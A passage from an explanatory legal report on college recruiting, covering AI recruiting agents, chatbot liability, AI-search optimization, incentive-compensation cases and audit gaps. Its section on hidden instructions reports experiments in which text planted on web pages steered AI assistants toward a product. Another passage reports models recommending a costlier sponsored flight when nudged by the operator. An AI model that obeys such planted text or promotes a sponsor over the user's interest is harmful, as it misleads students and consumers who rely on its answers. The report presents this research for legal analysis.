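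It is unclear whether the department still relies on the letter in late 2026. Paydar sent it six days before the Trump administration took office, and the department can withdraw guidance without a new rulemaking. Withdrawing it would not change the state laws against calling recruiters counselors or the regulations that already make a college responsible for what its recruiting contractors tell students.

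## Who is liable when an AI recruiter or an AI search answer misleads a student?

When a vendor's AI recruiting agent misleads a student, federal rules hold the college responsible, as they do for a human recruiter. When ChatGPT or Google gives a student a wrong answer about a college, the college is responsible if the error came from false material that its marketing agency published, but probably not if the assistant made the mistake on its own.

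### When the AI recruiter speaks for the college

The misrepresentation rules apply whether or not anyone meant to mislead. Suppose an AI recruiting agent wrongly tells a nurse that an online degree will qualify her for a license in her state. The college could face a penalty whether the vendor wrote the claim into the agent's instructions, the agent took it from an outdated page, or the model generated it without a source. The U.S. Department of Education considers all the circumstances when deciding whether a misrepresentation is substantial, so one mistake that the college quickly corrected would probably count for less than the same mistake on thousands of calls.

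The department's January 2025 warning was about human recruiters, but its three examples apply fairly easily to software. An AI agent might introduce itself as "Emma from the admissions office" and follow up from an address ending in ".edu." The department objected when OPM employees did this because students took them for college staff. The example does not fit exactly because Emma is not an employee, but the student is misled about both whether Emma works for the college and whether Emma is a person.

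In the letter, the department relied on the FTC's test for deception, under which a statement can be deceptive because of the overall impression it leaves, even if each sentence is literally true. A first name alone probably wouldn't mislead anyone, since people are used to software with names, but combining a realistic voice, a job in admissions and a college address probably would.

A college could reply that the agent speaks for the admissions office, as the college's website does. That is fair if the college's own staff run the software, but less convincing if a vendor writes the scripts and chooses whom to call, because students want to know when they are dealing with an outside company.

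The title "advisor" raises a similar problem. The department objected to recruiters who called themselves counselors while earning recognition for their sales. For software, which earns no recognition, the closest equivalent is its optimization target. If a vendor tunes an AI agent to increase enrollments and the college calls it an "AI admissions advisor," the title is misleading for the same reason. The title would be more accurate for an AI agent that only answers questions and has no enrollment goal. The New York and Massachusetts rules against calling recruiters counselors refer to agents, salespersons and recruiters, and it is unclear whether a court would apply those words to software.

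Claims that an online degree is "the same as" the campus version may be an even bigger risk with software. A college's website usually has far more pages about its campus programs than about a new online one. If a student asks who teaches the online courses, an agent searching the website may answer from the campus faculty page. Even if nobody meant to make a false claim, the college would still need evidence that the two programs share those teachers.

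### Air Canada's chatbot

Students can also seek compensation, and a small Canadian case shows how a claim over a chatbot might go. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page with a rule against claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for 1,630 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund, but did not get it.

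Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt had lost money by relying on the statement. Rivers found for Moffatt on each point. A correct page elsewhere on the website did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received about 651 dollars in damages for the difference between the price paid and the bereavement fare, plus interest and fees.

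Suppose a college's chatbot tells an applicant that students can apply for a scholarship after they enroll, but the scholarship page gives a deadline that has already passed. Under Rivers's reasoning, the college could owe the student the value of the scholarship.

The ruling does not bind American courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It claimed its contract terms protected it but never produced them, and it offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked. A college with a prominent warning and a signed enrollment agreement would have a better defense. The case also did not involve a vendor, so it does not settle how a college and its supplier should divide the cost.

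A vendor whose software produced a false statement would find it harder to escape a lawsuit than 2U did in the USC rankings case, because the vendor may well control the software's output. The FTC could also sue the vendor directly.

### Artificial voices and bots that must identify themselves

Another federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice." In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which enforces it, ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), callers must have prior consent, identify themselves and let people opt out. They could face class actions over AI calls made without consent. The law allows $500 in damages per unlawful call, so 5,000 such calls could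 cost $2.5 million.

*FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024), on the legal blog Inside Global Tech, reports that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) restrictions apply even if a live agent is controlling the voice. A vendor therefore cannot avoid them by having an employee supervise the call.

Whether the consent must be in writing is in dispute. The FCC requires written consent for telemarketing calls with an artificial voice, though it accepts ordinary consent for calls on behalf of tax-exempt nonprofits. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that district courts do not have to follow the FCC's reading of the law. Duane Morris' *The Fifth Circuit Green Lights Oral Consent Under The TCPA* explains that the federal appeals court that covers Texas then found that the statute does not require written consent. A federal court in Maryland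 agreed in March 2026, according to JD Supra's *Dialing Back FCC's Rule on Written Consent Requirement for Telemarketing Robocalls*. A for-profit college that calls students across the country would be safer getting written consent.

Someone who has agreed to receive calls may still not realize that the caller is software. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose during the call that they are using AI, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Top Six TCPA/Robocall Developments*.

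Some states already require disclosure, but under different conditions. Since 2019, California has banned using an online bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Utah requires businesses that use generative AI with consumers to disclose it if a consumer clearly asks. Maine bars businesses from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it is not.

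Under these laws, "Emma" would need to disclose that it is software at the start of a conversation in Maine, but in Utah only if the student asked. The California law concerns online bots, so it probably does not cover an ordinary phone call. It is also unclear whether public and nonprofit colleges count as businesses under each statute. A college that recruits nationally would find it simplest to have the agent disclose that it is AI at the start of every conversation.

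### How AI-search optimization works

In the second case, a student asks ChatGPT which online MBA would suit a working parent with $20,000 to spend. The college does not run ChatGPT, but it may have paid an agency to influence what ChatGPT reads.

*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) reviews 45 studies of this work and breaks the process into stages. First, the assistant either searches the web or answers from what its model learned in training. If it searches, it retrieves and ranks pages and puts a few into its context, the text the model reads before it responds. The model then writes an answer and cites some of those pages. The student reads the answer and may follow a link.

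An agency can work on several of these stages. It can help with retrieval by making a page easy for search software to find and matching it closely to questions students ask. It can add clear figures, dates and definitions for the model to quote, which can affect both the citation and the wording. It can also try to get other websites to mention the college.

The chance that an answer cites a college's page is the product of three probabilities: that the assistant searches the web, that the search retrieves the page, and that the assistant then cites it. In one study that Martinez covers, researchers asked ChatGPT the same questions repeatedly, and it did not search the web in about 58 percent of runs. The questions came from a small Swiss sample, so the rate for college searches could be quite different. Suppose ChatGPT searches 42 percent of the time, finds the college's page in 10 percent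 of those searches, and cites it in half of those cases. It would then cite the page in about 2.1 percent of answers.

If the agency's rewrite gets ChatGPT to cite the page 70 percent of the time after finding it, the total rises to 2.9 percent. But if the rewrite also lowers how often ChatGPT finds the page from 10 to 7 percent, the total falls back to 2.1 percent and the college gains nothing.

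*Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which tested 102 brands on a commercial tracking platform, found that a brand's stature was the main influence on its initial visibility. In another study that Martinez covers, of 112 startups, ChatGPT recognized 99.4 percent of their products by name but mentioned them in only 3.3 percent of general questions that did not name them. An AI search tool could likewise describe a small college accurately to students who ask about it but almost never recommend it to those who don't.

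Assistants also seem to favor third-party coverage over a company's own pages, although the evidence is observational and comes from industry-supported research. Agencies therefore have a reason to seek mentions in news articles, directories and "best of" lists.

### What the experiments found

The field takes its name from *GEO: Generative Engine Optimization*, which Aggarwal and colleagues first released in November 2023. They gathered 10,000 queries and had GPT-3.5 answer each one from its top five Google results. They then rewrote one of those pages using one of nine methods and measured how much of the answer drew on it, giving more weight to text near the top.

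An unchanged page had an average share of 19.3 percent. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2 percent, a relative gain of about 41 percent, and adding statistics raised it to 25.2 percent. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7 percent. When some pages gained share, others lost it. Adding citations to sources raised the share of pages ranked fifth by 115 percent and lowered the share of pages ranked first by 30 percent.

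Marketers often cite this study as proof that optimization raises visibility by up to 40 percent. Martinez rejects that as a general claim because the researchers had already given the model the page. They did not test whether an assistant would find it, measure clicks or sales, or strictly require the added statistics to be true.

Later experiments have been less encouraging for the agencies. In 2025, Puerto and colleagues tested 54 combinations of rewriting methods and subject areas, and only three produced a significant gain, none of them in question answering. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the same methods, which suggests a technique may stop working once every college buys it.

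In 2026, Kim and colleagues built a test that included the search stage and used about 171,000 documents. Rewriting the body of a page made it 9 percent less likely to reach the top 20 results and cut final citations by 6 percent. Another 2026 experiment, with 252,000 trials on six models, found that a page's relevance and its position in the context had the most influence on the first citation.

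Evidence that this work brings in customers is weaker still. On one website, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after an optimization program, but visits to unoptimized pages also grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the work had multiplied visits by 1.82, but a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none, did not rule out chance.

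A college can also infer little about one AI assistant from its results on another. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites an experiment in which four AI search engines received the same questions and had very few citations in common. A college that paid to appear more prominently in ChatGPT might see no benefit on Google.

### Accurate pages, planted endorsements and hidden instructions

The same techniques can be used honestly or dishonestly, with different legal consequences. Martinez proposes four tests. Rewriting must preserve the facts and their qualifications. Statistics, reviews and references must be genuine. The page must inform readers and contain no hidden commands to the AI model. It must also disclose commercial interests and not make up criticism of competitors.

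A college that publishes its tuition, completion rate and licensing results in a clear table passes all of these tests. The table helps students as well as software. Much of the University of Minnesota's advice is of this kind.

Planted endorsements fail the tests. An agency might write fake student reviews or pay a website to put a college on its list of best programs without disclosing the payment. An AI assistant may then cite the list as though it were independent. Even a genuine endorsement can mislead if the reader does not know the college paid for it.

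Hidden instructions are text that a publisher places on a page for an AI model, not human readers, to make the model favor a product. In experiments by Nestaas and colleagues (2025), manipulated pages increased how often a commercial assistant recommended a made-up camera from 34 to 59 percent. In an earlier test, another team moved a target up by about three places on a Perplexity model. The researchers controlled the pages in both experiments, and the companies have since changed their products, so success rates could be lower today. Defenses can cut the success rates of some attacks by up to about 80 percent.

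No honest purpose requires hiding instructions from students, so a court would readily see this as deceptive if the result misled someone. Cases are harder when every sentence on a page is accurate. Suppose an agency writes that graduates "earn up to $120,000," which is true of one graduate, and an AI assistant shortens this to "graduates earn $120,000." The assistant made the error, but the original sentence was already likely to mislead. An agency that writes for AI assistants should also expect them to drop qualifications.

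### Who made the false statement?

Errors in AI search are common enough for liability to matter. In a 2026 study, Xu and colleagues checked about 98,000 claims from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, and found that the cited sources did not adequately support around 11 percent. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of false claims may be lower. If unsupported claims were scattered at random, a summary with ten claims would have about a 69 percent chance of containing at least one.

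Liability under the federal rules depends on who made the statement. An AI company usually has no agreement to market or recruit for the college, so its assistant's answer does not normally count as the college's statement.

The marketing agency does have an agreement with the college. The regulation also covers statements made "directly or indirectly" to students or the public. If an agency publishes a false job placement rate and an AI assistant repeats it, the student has received the agency's statement indirectly, and the college is responsible. The violation does not depend on the assistant, since the agency had already made the false claim to the public.

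| Where the error came from | Is the college responsible under federal aid rules? | Who else might be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| The college's own page is false or out of date | Yes | The agency, if it wrote the page |
| The agency publishes a false statistic or fake review | Yes | The agency |
| A website hides the college's payment for a "best program" listing | Probably | The website, and perhaps the agency |
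| The assistant misreads an accurate page | Probably not | Possibly the AI company, but the law is unsettled |

The first three rows assume that the misrepresentation is substantial. The third is less certain than the first two because the regulations concern false statements about the college, and a paid "best program" label may be only an opinion. But the department's examples of misrepresentation include false claims about who recommends a college's courses.

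In a case like the USC rankings lawsuit, an assistant that repeats a college's false statistics would be in a position similar to that of U.S. News, and the college would be in USC's position. An agency that made up the statistics would be in a worse position than 2U.

The agency may also be liable for equipping someone else to mislead. The department's 2025 letter quotes *Waltham Precision Instrument Co. v. FTC*, a 1964 appeals court decision which held that companies break the law if they give others the means to mislead the public. The case concerned the misuse of a trade name for watches, so applying it to web pages written for AI assistants would be a new step, though a fairly natural one.

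If the AI assistant itself introduced the error, the student may have nobody to recover damages from. The college did not make the statement, and *Moffatt* is of limited help against the AI company, because Air Canada's chatbot was giving the airline's own prices to its own customer, while ChatGPT is describing another organization's degree. A student who relied on a free assistant's answer would also find it harder to show that the AI company owed them a duty of care.

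The college's liability may change once it knows that an AI answer about it is wrong. For example, an agency that tracks AI answers might tell the college that ChatGPT overstates its graduation rate. The regulations do not clearly require the college to correct someone else's mistake. But if its recruiter tells an applicant that "ChatGPT is right about us," the college has made the false claim itself.

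Students will also have trouble proving what an assistant told them. Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews two months apart and found that only 18 percent of the cited pages overlapped, versus 45 percent for ordinary search results. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but a student without one may get a different answer when asking the same question a year later.

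### Paid recommendations presented as independent

The FTC has already brought cases over practices similar to planted endorsements. Victory Media ran magazines and websites for members of the military, including a tool called Matchmaker that claimed to search for "military friendly" schools. The FTC (2017) alleged that from mid-2015 the tool listed only schools that had paid, including some that Victory Media itself had not rated as military friendly. The company also allegedly recommended schools in articles, emails and social media posts without disclosing that the schools had paid for the recommendations.

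The FTC finalized its order against Victory Media in 2018. The company may not misrepresent the scope of its search tools or present paid advertising as independent content, and it must disclose its connections to any school it endorses.

LendEDU, a website that compared student loans, claimed that its rankings were objective. The FTC alleged in 2020 that the company sold higher rankings to lenders. The agency also alleged that LendEDU's employees, their relatives and other associates had written or made up 90 percent of the company's 126 reviews on Trustpilot, and that all of these gave it five stars. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000, and later that year the FTC approved a final order that barred it from misrepresenting how payments influence its content.

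Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC acted against the websites, not the schools and lenders that paid them. This suggests a website that sells places on a list of best colleges would be the first target today, even if the buyers mainly wanted AI assistants to read the list. A college that has a marketing agreement with the website could still be liable under the federal aid rules.

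These cases are harder to apply to the AI company. Victory Media and LendEDU knowingly sold their rankings. The operator of an AI assistant that cites a paid list normally receives nothing from the college and may not know about the payment. The comparison would be much closer if an AI company sold places in its answers and described the answers as independent.

### Advertising inside AI assistants

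OpenAI says the ads it shows in ChatGPT do not influence the answers. It began testing them in the United States in February 2026 and had expanded to at least five other countries by August, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads carry a "sponsored" label, appear separately from the answer and are shown to adults on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18, so a college's ads would mainly reach adults, who are also the main market for online degrees.

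Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, compared the official policies of several assistants as of May 2026:

| Assistant | Paid placement |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labeled ads below the answer |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads below the answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads above, below and in some countries within the overview |
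| Meta AI | Shopping features; no disclosed paid placement in chats |
| Perplexity | Product listings, but companies cannot pay to appear in them |
| Claude | No ads |

In a preliminary American study, the search marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). The rate for questions about colleges could be higher or lower.

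OpenAI also changed its ad rules four times between March and August; it initially kept ads away from sensitive topics such as health, but by August it allowed some health and finance ads (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

A labeled ad raises few new legal questions. The college or its agency writes it, so the college is responsible if it is false. But buying the ad also creates an agreement for the AI company to provide advertising to the college, and a literal reading of the federal rules could make the college responsible for the assistant's other statements about it. It would be more sensible for the department to limit the college's responsibility to the ad, since OpenAI says that advertisers have no influence over its answers.

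The label is important because people often fail to notice ads in an AI model's answer, according to research that Qiu and Mei review. Models will also promote a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much when the operator gently encouraged them to. In its own tests on 12 models, a short request for a comparison table was enough to stop the sponsored recommendations, though a student would have to know to ask for one.

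An OPM that recruits for several colleges could build a chatbot that steers students toward the program that pays it the most. This would be a conversational version of the program directory 2U ran, and the FTC's two cases suggest the steering would be deceptive if the chatbot claimed to be independent.

OpenAI has since begun to combine paid placement with recruiting software. In September 2026, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a person click an ad in ChatGPT and chat with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. A college could use one to answer questions about its degrees. The student would still be in ChatGPT, but the agent would represent the college, so the college would probably be as responsible for the agent's statements as for those of an AI recruiter on the phone.

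## Why were banned payments so hard to detect?

Federal oversight relied on colleges to tell auditors about their contracts with online program managers (OPMs), and for years most auditors' instructions did not mention OPMs. A recruiting company could also call its commissions a flat fee, and a university could keep enrollment quotas out of the pay plan that an auditor would read. All the settled cases below began when an insider sued.

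### Who checks, and what they missed

The Department of Education relies mainly on annual compliance audits, in which an independent auditor tests whether a college follows the federal student aid rules. Nearly every college that receives the aid must be audited, and the department reads the results. Department staff also conduct program reviews, in which they examine records and interview employees and students. They review relatively few colleges each year, generally those they consider high-risk.

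Auditors of for-profit colleges follow a guide from the department's inspector general. Auditors of public and nonprofit colleges use the Compliance Supplement, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) publishes with material from each agency.

In its 2022 report, GAO examined whether following these instructions would uncover banned payments. It compared the instructions with the law, read the department's findings of violations from 2012 to 2020, and interviewed department officials, three audit firms and a state audit office. Each of the four audit organizations had audited at least one college with an OPM, but four are too few to represent the profession.

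The Compliance Supplement instructed auditors to find out whether a college used an outside recruiter, obtain the contract and look for terms that might break the incentive compensation ban. But it did not mention OPMs, cite the 2011 letter that sets the conditions for sharing tuition, or instruct auditors to check how a contractor paid its own recruiters. Auditors told GAO that they generally do not consider guidance that the Supplement leaves out. An auditor could therefore read a tuition-share contract without knowing the conditions it had to meet, and would probably miss any bonuses the company paid its recruiters.

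The inspector general's guide had better instructions, covering both the letter and recruiters' pay. But it applied to few colleges with OPMs, because most of them were public or nonprofit.

Auditors also depended on colleges to mention the contracts. Officials from two audit organizations said that no college they audited had told them about an OPM that recruited, and an official from a third believed that colleges ran their online programs themselves. GAO found from public information that all three organizations had audited colleges with OPM contracts. Auditors suggested that college officials tend to think about recruiting for the whole college and may forget a company that recruits for one online degree.

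Program reviewers had similar trouble. One college did not disclose its OPM, and the department learned of the arrangement only when it reviewed the company. Few of the college's staff knew what the OPM did. Other colleges withheld or blacked out parts of their contracts because they wrongly believed that the 2011 letter exempted bundled services from review. The department eventually obtained the contracts, in one case after warning a college that it could not use the OPM for recruiting unless it provided the contract. These gaps help explain why no audit or program review had found a violation involving an OPM since 2012.

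GAO recommended better instructions for auditors and for colleges, and the department agreed to both. GAO lists the first recommendation as implemented. In November 2022 the department sent OMB revisions that name OPMs, cite the 2011 letter and direct auditors to check what contractors pay their recruiters. The second recommendation is still open. The department has told colleges to hand over their recruiting contracts during program reviews but has not given them equivalent instructions for the annual audits, which far more colleges undergo. In June 2026 it said it was still working on this.

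### The attempt to supervise contractors directly

The department also tried to bring OPMs under its own authority. Federal law defines a third-party servicer as a company that a college hires to administer any part of its federal aid programs, such as processing applications. A servicer shares liability with the college for violations and must undergo its own annual audit, and the department can fine or ban it. Most OPMs do not handle federal aid, and the department had reviewed one of the largest and decided that it was not a servicer.

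In February 2023, the U.S. Department of Education took a much broader view in *Requirements and Responsibilities for Third-Party Servicers and Institutions*, known as GEN-23-03, which treated most outside work for a college as part of running its aid programs. A company would become a third-party servicer if it spoke with prospective students to recruit them, helped them apply, worked to keep them enrolled or taught any part of a program eligible for federal aid. So would a software provider with access to the systems a college used for recruiting, admissions or aid. Colleges would have to report each contract within 10 days of signing it.

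The guidance did not mention AI, but it would probably have covered most vendors of AI recruiting agents, because their software contacts prospective students. It would also have covered an aid-optimization vendor that could view student records in a college's financial aid system. It would probably not have covered an agency that only rewrote a college's public web pages for AI search, since it generally exempted marketing firms with no role in the programs.

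The American Council on Education (ACE, 2023) objected on behalf of dozens of higher education associations. It estimated that the number of servicers would rise from several hundred to tens of thousands, including hospitals that train student nurses, publishers of electronic textbooks, and police departments that help compile campus crime statistics. Each could need an annual audit costing $40,000 to $50,000. A ban on foreign servicers would have ended many study-abroad programs. ACE also argued that the volume of reports would make real problems harder to find.

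There were also serious legal objections. ACE said the law covers companies that administer student aid, and that recruiting and teaching are not administering aid. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Department of Education Issues New Guidance on Third-Party Servicers* (2023) noted that the department's regulation excludes "providing computer services or software" from the definition of a third-party servicer. The department had not withdrawn that regulation. 2U sued in April 2023, arguing that the department had rewritten the statutory definition on its own.

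These objections were mostly about how broad the guidance was. ACE acknowledged that some OPM relationships had harmed students and said that requiring OPMs and their colleges to provide more information was "an appropriate step." A rule requiring colleges to report only the companies that recruit for them would have avoided most of the complaints about hospitals and textbooks, although 2U might still have sued.

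The U.S. Department of Education first told colleges to report by May 2023, then moved the date to September. In April, after more than 1,000 comments, it postponed the guidance again and said study-abroad programs would not count, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2023). The next month, the department's *Update to Third-Party Servicer Guidance in GEN-23-03* (2023) removed the effective date and dropped the ban on foreign servicers. The department promised a revised version but never published one.

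The Education Department agreed in October 2024 to rescind its 2023 guidance on third-party servicers as part of negotiations to settle 2U's lawsuit, according to EDUCAUSE's *ED Formally Rescinds 2023 Guidance Letter on Third Party Servicers* (2024), and did so on November 14. The older, narrower guidance remained in effect. The department still had no direct authority over most OPMs and no complete list of their contracts.

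### Study Across the Pond and its "flat fees"

Study Across the Pond, a Massachusetts company, recruited Americans for British universities. In a $1.3 million settlement in February 2026, the company and its co-founder, John Borhaug, admitted a list of facts set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*.

Study Across the Pond took a share of the tuition that its recruits paid, and the share often rose once the firm had recruited more than a set number of students. It generally did not tell students about these payments. By 2013 the firm and Borhaug knew about both the ban and the 2011 letter. When universities asked whether the contracts were permissible, the firm said they were, and sometimes suggested a "flat fee" instead.

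The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America's Complaint in Partial Intervention* (2024) includes allegations that the firm did not admit. According to the complaint, the University of Liverpool agreed to pay 12.5 percent of first-year tuition for each of the first 30 students and 15 percent for each one after that. Bangor University's rate started at 20 percent and rose to 30 percent from the 21st student. If tuition were £15,000, Bangor would pay £3,000 for the tenth student and £4,500 for the 21st.

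In 2013, the University of Exeter asked whether it was illegal to pay commission on American students with federal loans. An employee of the firm answered that the rule did not apply and offered a flat fee equivalent to the commission. Borhaug confirmed the offer. In 2016, the University of Southampton signed a contract for an annual fee "regardless of the number of students who enroll." Borhaug allegedly told an employee to agree verbally on £2,000 per student that year, with increases later, and not to put this in writing.

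An auditor who saw only the contract would find nothing wrong. Suppose a university pays a firm £20,000, £24,000 and £14,000 over three years, and the firm recruits 10, 12 and 7 students in those years. The payment looks like a flat fee in any single year, but the three years together show a rate of £2,000 per student. To detect the commission, the auditor needs several years of payments and a count of the students the firm recruited.

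According to the complaint, Bangor signed a £15,500 flat-fee contract in 2020 that covered only American students and removed them from its tuition-share contract. It allegedly kept paying commission on them. When Bangor sought to renew its access to federal loans in 2022, its head of international recruitment allegedly told a colleague not to send the department the original contract. The government believes Bangor also did not show that contract to its auditor.

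Auditors had little chance to catch the earlier payments because they did not have to test foreign universities for compliance with the ban until the fiscal year ending in December 2020.

The complaint also describes the firm's bonuses to its own recruiters, including a 2020 offer to one recruiter of $50 for each application after the fiftieth, or $65 in the busiest season, plus $1,500 if at least 48 percent of the applicants enrolled at partner universities. With 100 applicants outside the busiest season, the recruiter would earn $2,500 for applications and another $1,500 if at least 48 of them enrolled.

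Borhaug may have believed that the contracts would pass an audit. After Southampton sent the firm the new audit guide in 2021, he wrote to an employee that universities could put the permitted wording into their contracts. But the ban depends on how the money moves, regardless of what a contract says.

The case shows that the government can take action against a contractor even though the Department of Education cannot. The False Claims Act applies to anyone who knowingly causes another party to submit a false claim, and a university that claims federal loan money after promising to obey the ban may be making one. The government sued only the firm and Borhaug, although the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Student Recruiting Firm and Co-Founder to Pay $1.3M* alleges that at least 28 British schools took part. The PIE News, which covers international education, asked the universities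 it named for comment and received no reply. The settlement includes no finding of liability.

### Quotas outside the pay plan at Grand Canyon

Michelle Mackillop recruited students for Grand Canyon University in Phoenix from 2009 to 2017, when the university and its parent, Grand Canyon Education, were a single for-profit business. They have since separated, and the company now serves the university and other partners for a percentage of tuition, much as an OPM does. A 2025 company filing shows that 89 percent of its service revenue came from the university.

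Mackillop sued both in 2018 under the False Claims Act, alleging that Grand Canyon paid its recruiters, whom it called counselors, based on how many students they enrolled. Grand Canyon's written pay plan promised every counselor a raise with each year of service, regardless of performance. But a separate pamphlet of "job expectations" set the number of new students each counselor should bring in every year, counting only those who completed their first course.

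| Years in the job | Salary | New students expected per year |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | $40,000 | 28 |
| 1 to 2 | $45,000 | 40 |
| 2 to 3 | $55,000 | 50 |
| 3 or more | $70,000 | 70 |

The salaries come from the 2017 plan and the student numbers from the pamphlet in use at the time. According to Judge William Young's *Memorandum & Order* (2022), Grand Canyon kept the two documents separate on a lawyer's advice. An auditor who asked only for the pay plan would have seen a salary scale based on years of service.

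Grand Canyon could give counselors who missed the target a written warning, then formal discipline, and could fire them if they did not improve. Counselors under discipline also lost the right to work from home. A counselor fired in the eleventh month would never receive the first raise, so the target could affect pay without appearing in the pay plan. Grand Canyon fired 79 counselors for performance in 2017 and 2018.

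Grand Canyon had a reasonable reply. Over the same two years, it promoted 44 counselors who were under discipline, which suggests that missing the target did not automatically block a raise. It had also consulted lawyers when designing the plans, although the law firm Steptoe notes that the court saw evidence that Grand Canyon had ignored its lawyers' explicit instructions. In September 2022, Young refused to decide the case for Grand Canyon, ruling that a trial would have to settle whether the plans broke the ban in practice.

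Grand Canyon settled shortly before the trial, paying $28 million without admitting liability. The whistleblower's lawyers, Morgan Verkamp, report that Mackillop received 29 percent. The federal government received $19.9 million, according to *Trump's Education Dept Cancelled $38 Million Fine Against Grand Canyon U* (2026), published by Republic Report, a website highly critical of for-profit colleges. The settlement equaled about 3 percent of the $978 million in federal grants and loans that the university received in 2023–24.

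According to Republic Report, Mackillop's complaint also alleges that managers trained counselors in high-pressure selling and that a colleague enrolled homeless veterans in online programs even if they had no computer. No court has decided whether these allegations are true.

### The insiders who sued

Two smaller settlements involved Joined Inc., a recruiting company. Oral Roberts University in Oklahoma paid $303,502 to resolve allegations that it gave Joined a share of recruits' tuition from 2014 to 2016 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Oral Roberts University to Pay Over $300,000*). San Diego Christian College paid $225,000 in 2020 over the same kind of arrangement. The Department of Justice based that amount on what the college could afford.

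Maurice Shoe, a co-owner of Joined, brought the lawsuit. Shoe argued that the bundled services exception could not apply, partly because another client, North Greenville University, allegedly owned a third of the company. The law firm Hogan Lovells thought the Justice Department's pursuit of the case might mean that the department did not consider the exception a valid defense. The colleges settled, so no court decided whether the exception applied.

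These whistleblowers were close to the payments. Mackillop worked under the student targets, and Shoe co-owned a company that received tuition shares. Hitrost, which sued Study Across the Pond, belonged to a former lead recruiter for one of that company's client universities. None of them needed a college to disclose a contract. They also had money to gain. Hitrost received $240,500, and Shoe received $45,000 from the Oral Roberts settlement. Their claims therefore need careful checking, but the prospect of money also brings forward people who would otherwise stay silent.

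Colleges that replace a call center with an AI recruiting agent will have fewer witnesses to violations of the incentive compensation ban. A human recruiter knows when a manager sets an enrollment quota, but perhaps only a few engineers and managers know when a vendor tunes software toward enrollments, and they may never have heard of the ban.

### The 2026 audit alert

On July 21, 2026, the Education Department's Office of Inspector General sent auditors an alert about Study Across the Pond. The office warned of payments that only look compliant on paper, contracts and invoices that leave out how a company calculates its pay, and inaccurate descriptions of recruiting arrangements. It told auditors to approach what colleges give them with "a questioning mindset" and to follow up when documents conflict.

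The alert could help an auditor who already has a suspicious contract. Southampton's payments, for example, would look odd beside its enrollment records. The alert is less useful when a college hides a contract entirely, because it adds no audit procedures and does not require colleges to disclose anything more. Accountants who follow it must also doubt the clients who hire them, which may be uncomfortable.

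### What changes with the administration

Federal officials had also pursued Grand Canyon for misleading students about prices, but dropped those actions in 2025. In October 2023 the department fined the university $37.7 million. Investigators found that it had advertised some doctoral programs at $40,000 to $49,000, when fewer than 2 percent of graduates paid that little, and that it had misled more than 7,500 students. Grand Canyon appealed and said the Biden administration was targeting it for political and religious reasons.

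The department cancelled the fine in May 2025, under the Trump administration, and said it would not "persecute and prosecute" colleges over their religion. According to Republic Report, the department offered no evidence that religion had motivated the fine.

The FTC dropped its own lawsuit over the doctoral programs that August and cannot bring the same case again (Federal Trade Commission, *Stipulation of Dismissal with Prejudice*, 2025). FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson gave partly legal reasons (*Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025). The FTC had lost ground in two rulings on motions to dismiss, and Grand Canyon had beaten the Education Department in a related appeal. Ferguson also noted that the case came from the previous administration. The change of government probably mattered, but the FTC's case had real weaknesses too.

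The whistleblower cases continued across changes of administration. Mackillop sued during Trump's first term, and the Justice Department declined to join in 2020. The suit continued through Biden's term, and Trump's Justice Department approved the settlement in 2025. Biden's Justice Department joined the case against Study Across the Pond, and Trump's completed it. An administration can cancel a fine or withdraw guidance with little notice, but it cannot let a whistleblower's suit lapse, though it can ask a court to dismiss it. Its decision whether to join also affects how much money and evidence the whistleblower has.

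The Biden administration abandoned its own third-party servicer guidance, so not every reversal followed an election. Lawsuits are also slow. Study Across the Pond settled five years after Hitrost sued, and Grand Canyon paid more than seven years after Mackillop filed.

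## What did states and universities change in the contracts?

In 2024 Minnesota barred its public colleges from signing new contracts that give an online program manager (OPM) a share of tuition. Ohio passed a milder law in 2025 that requires colleges to disclose their OPMs, and the University of California now discourages tuition sharing but doesn't forbid it. These rules do little about the contract clauses that made bad deals hard to leave, and they cover only some AI vendors.

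### The clauses that tied colleges down

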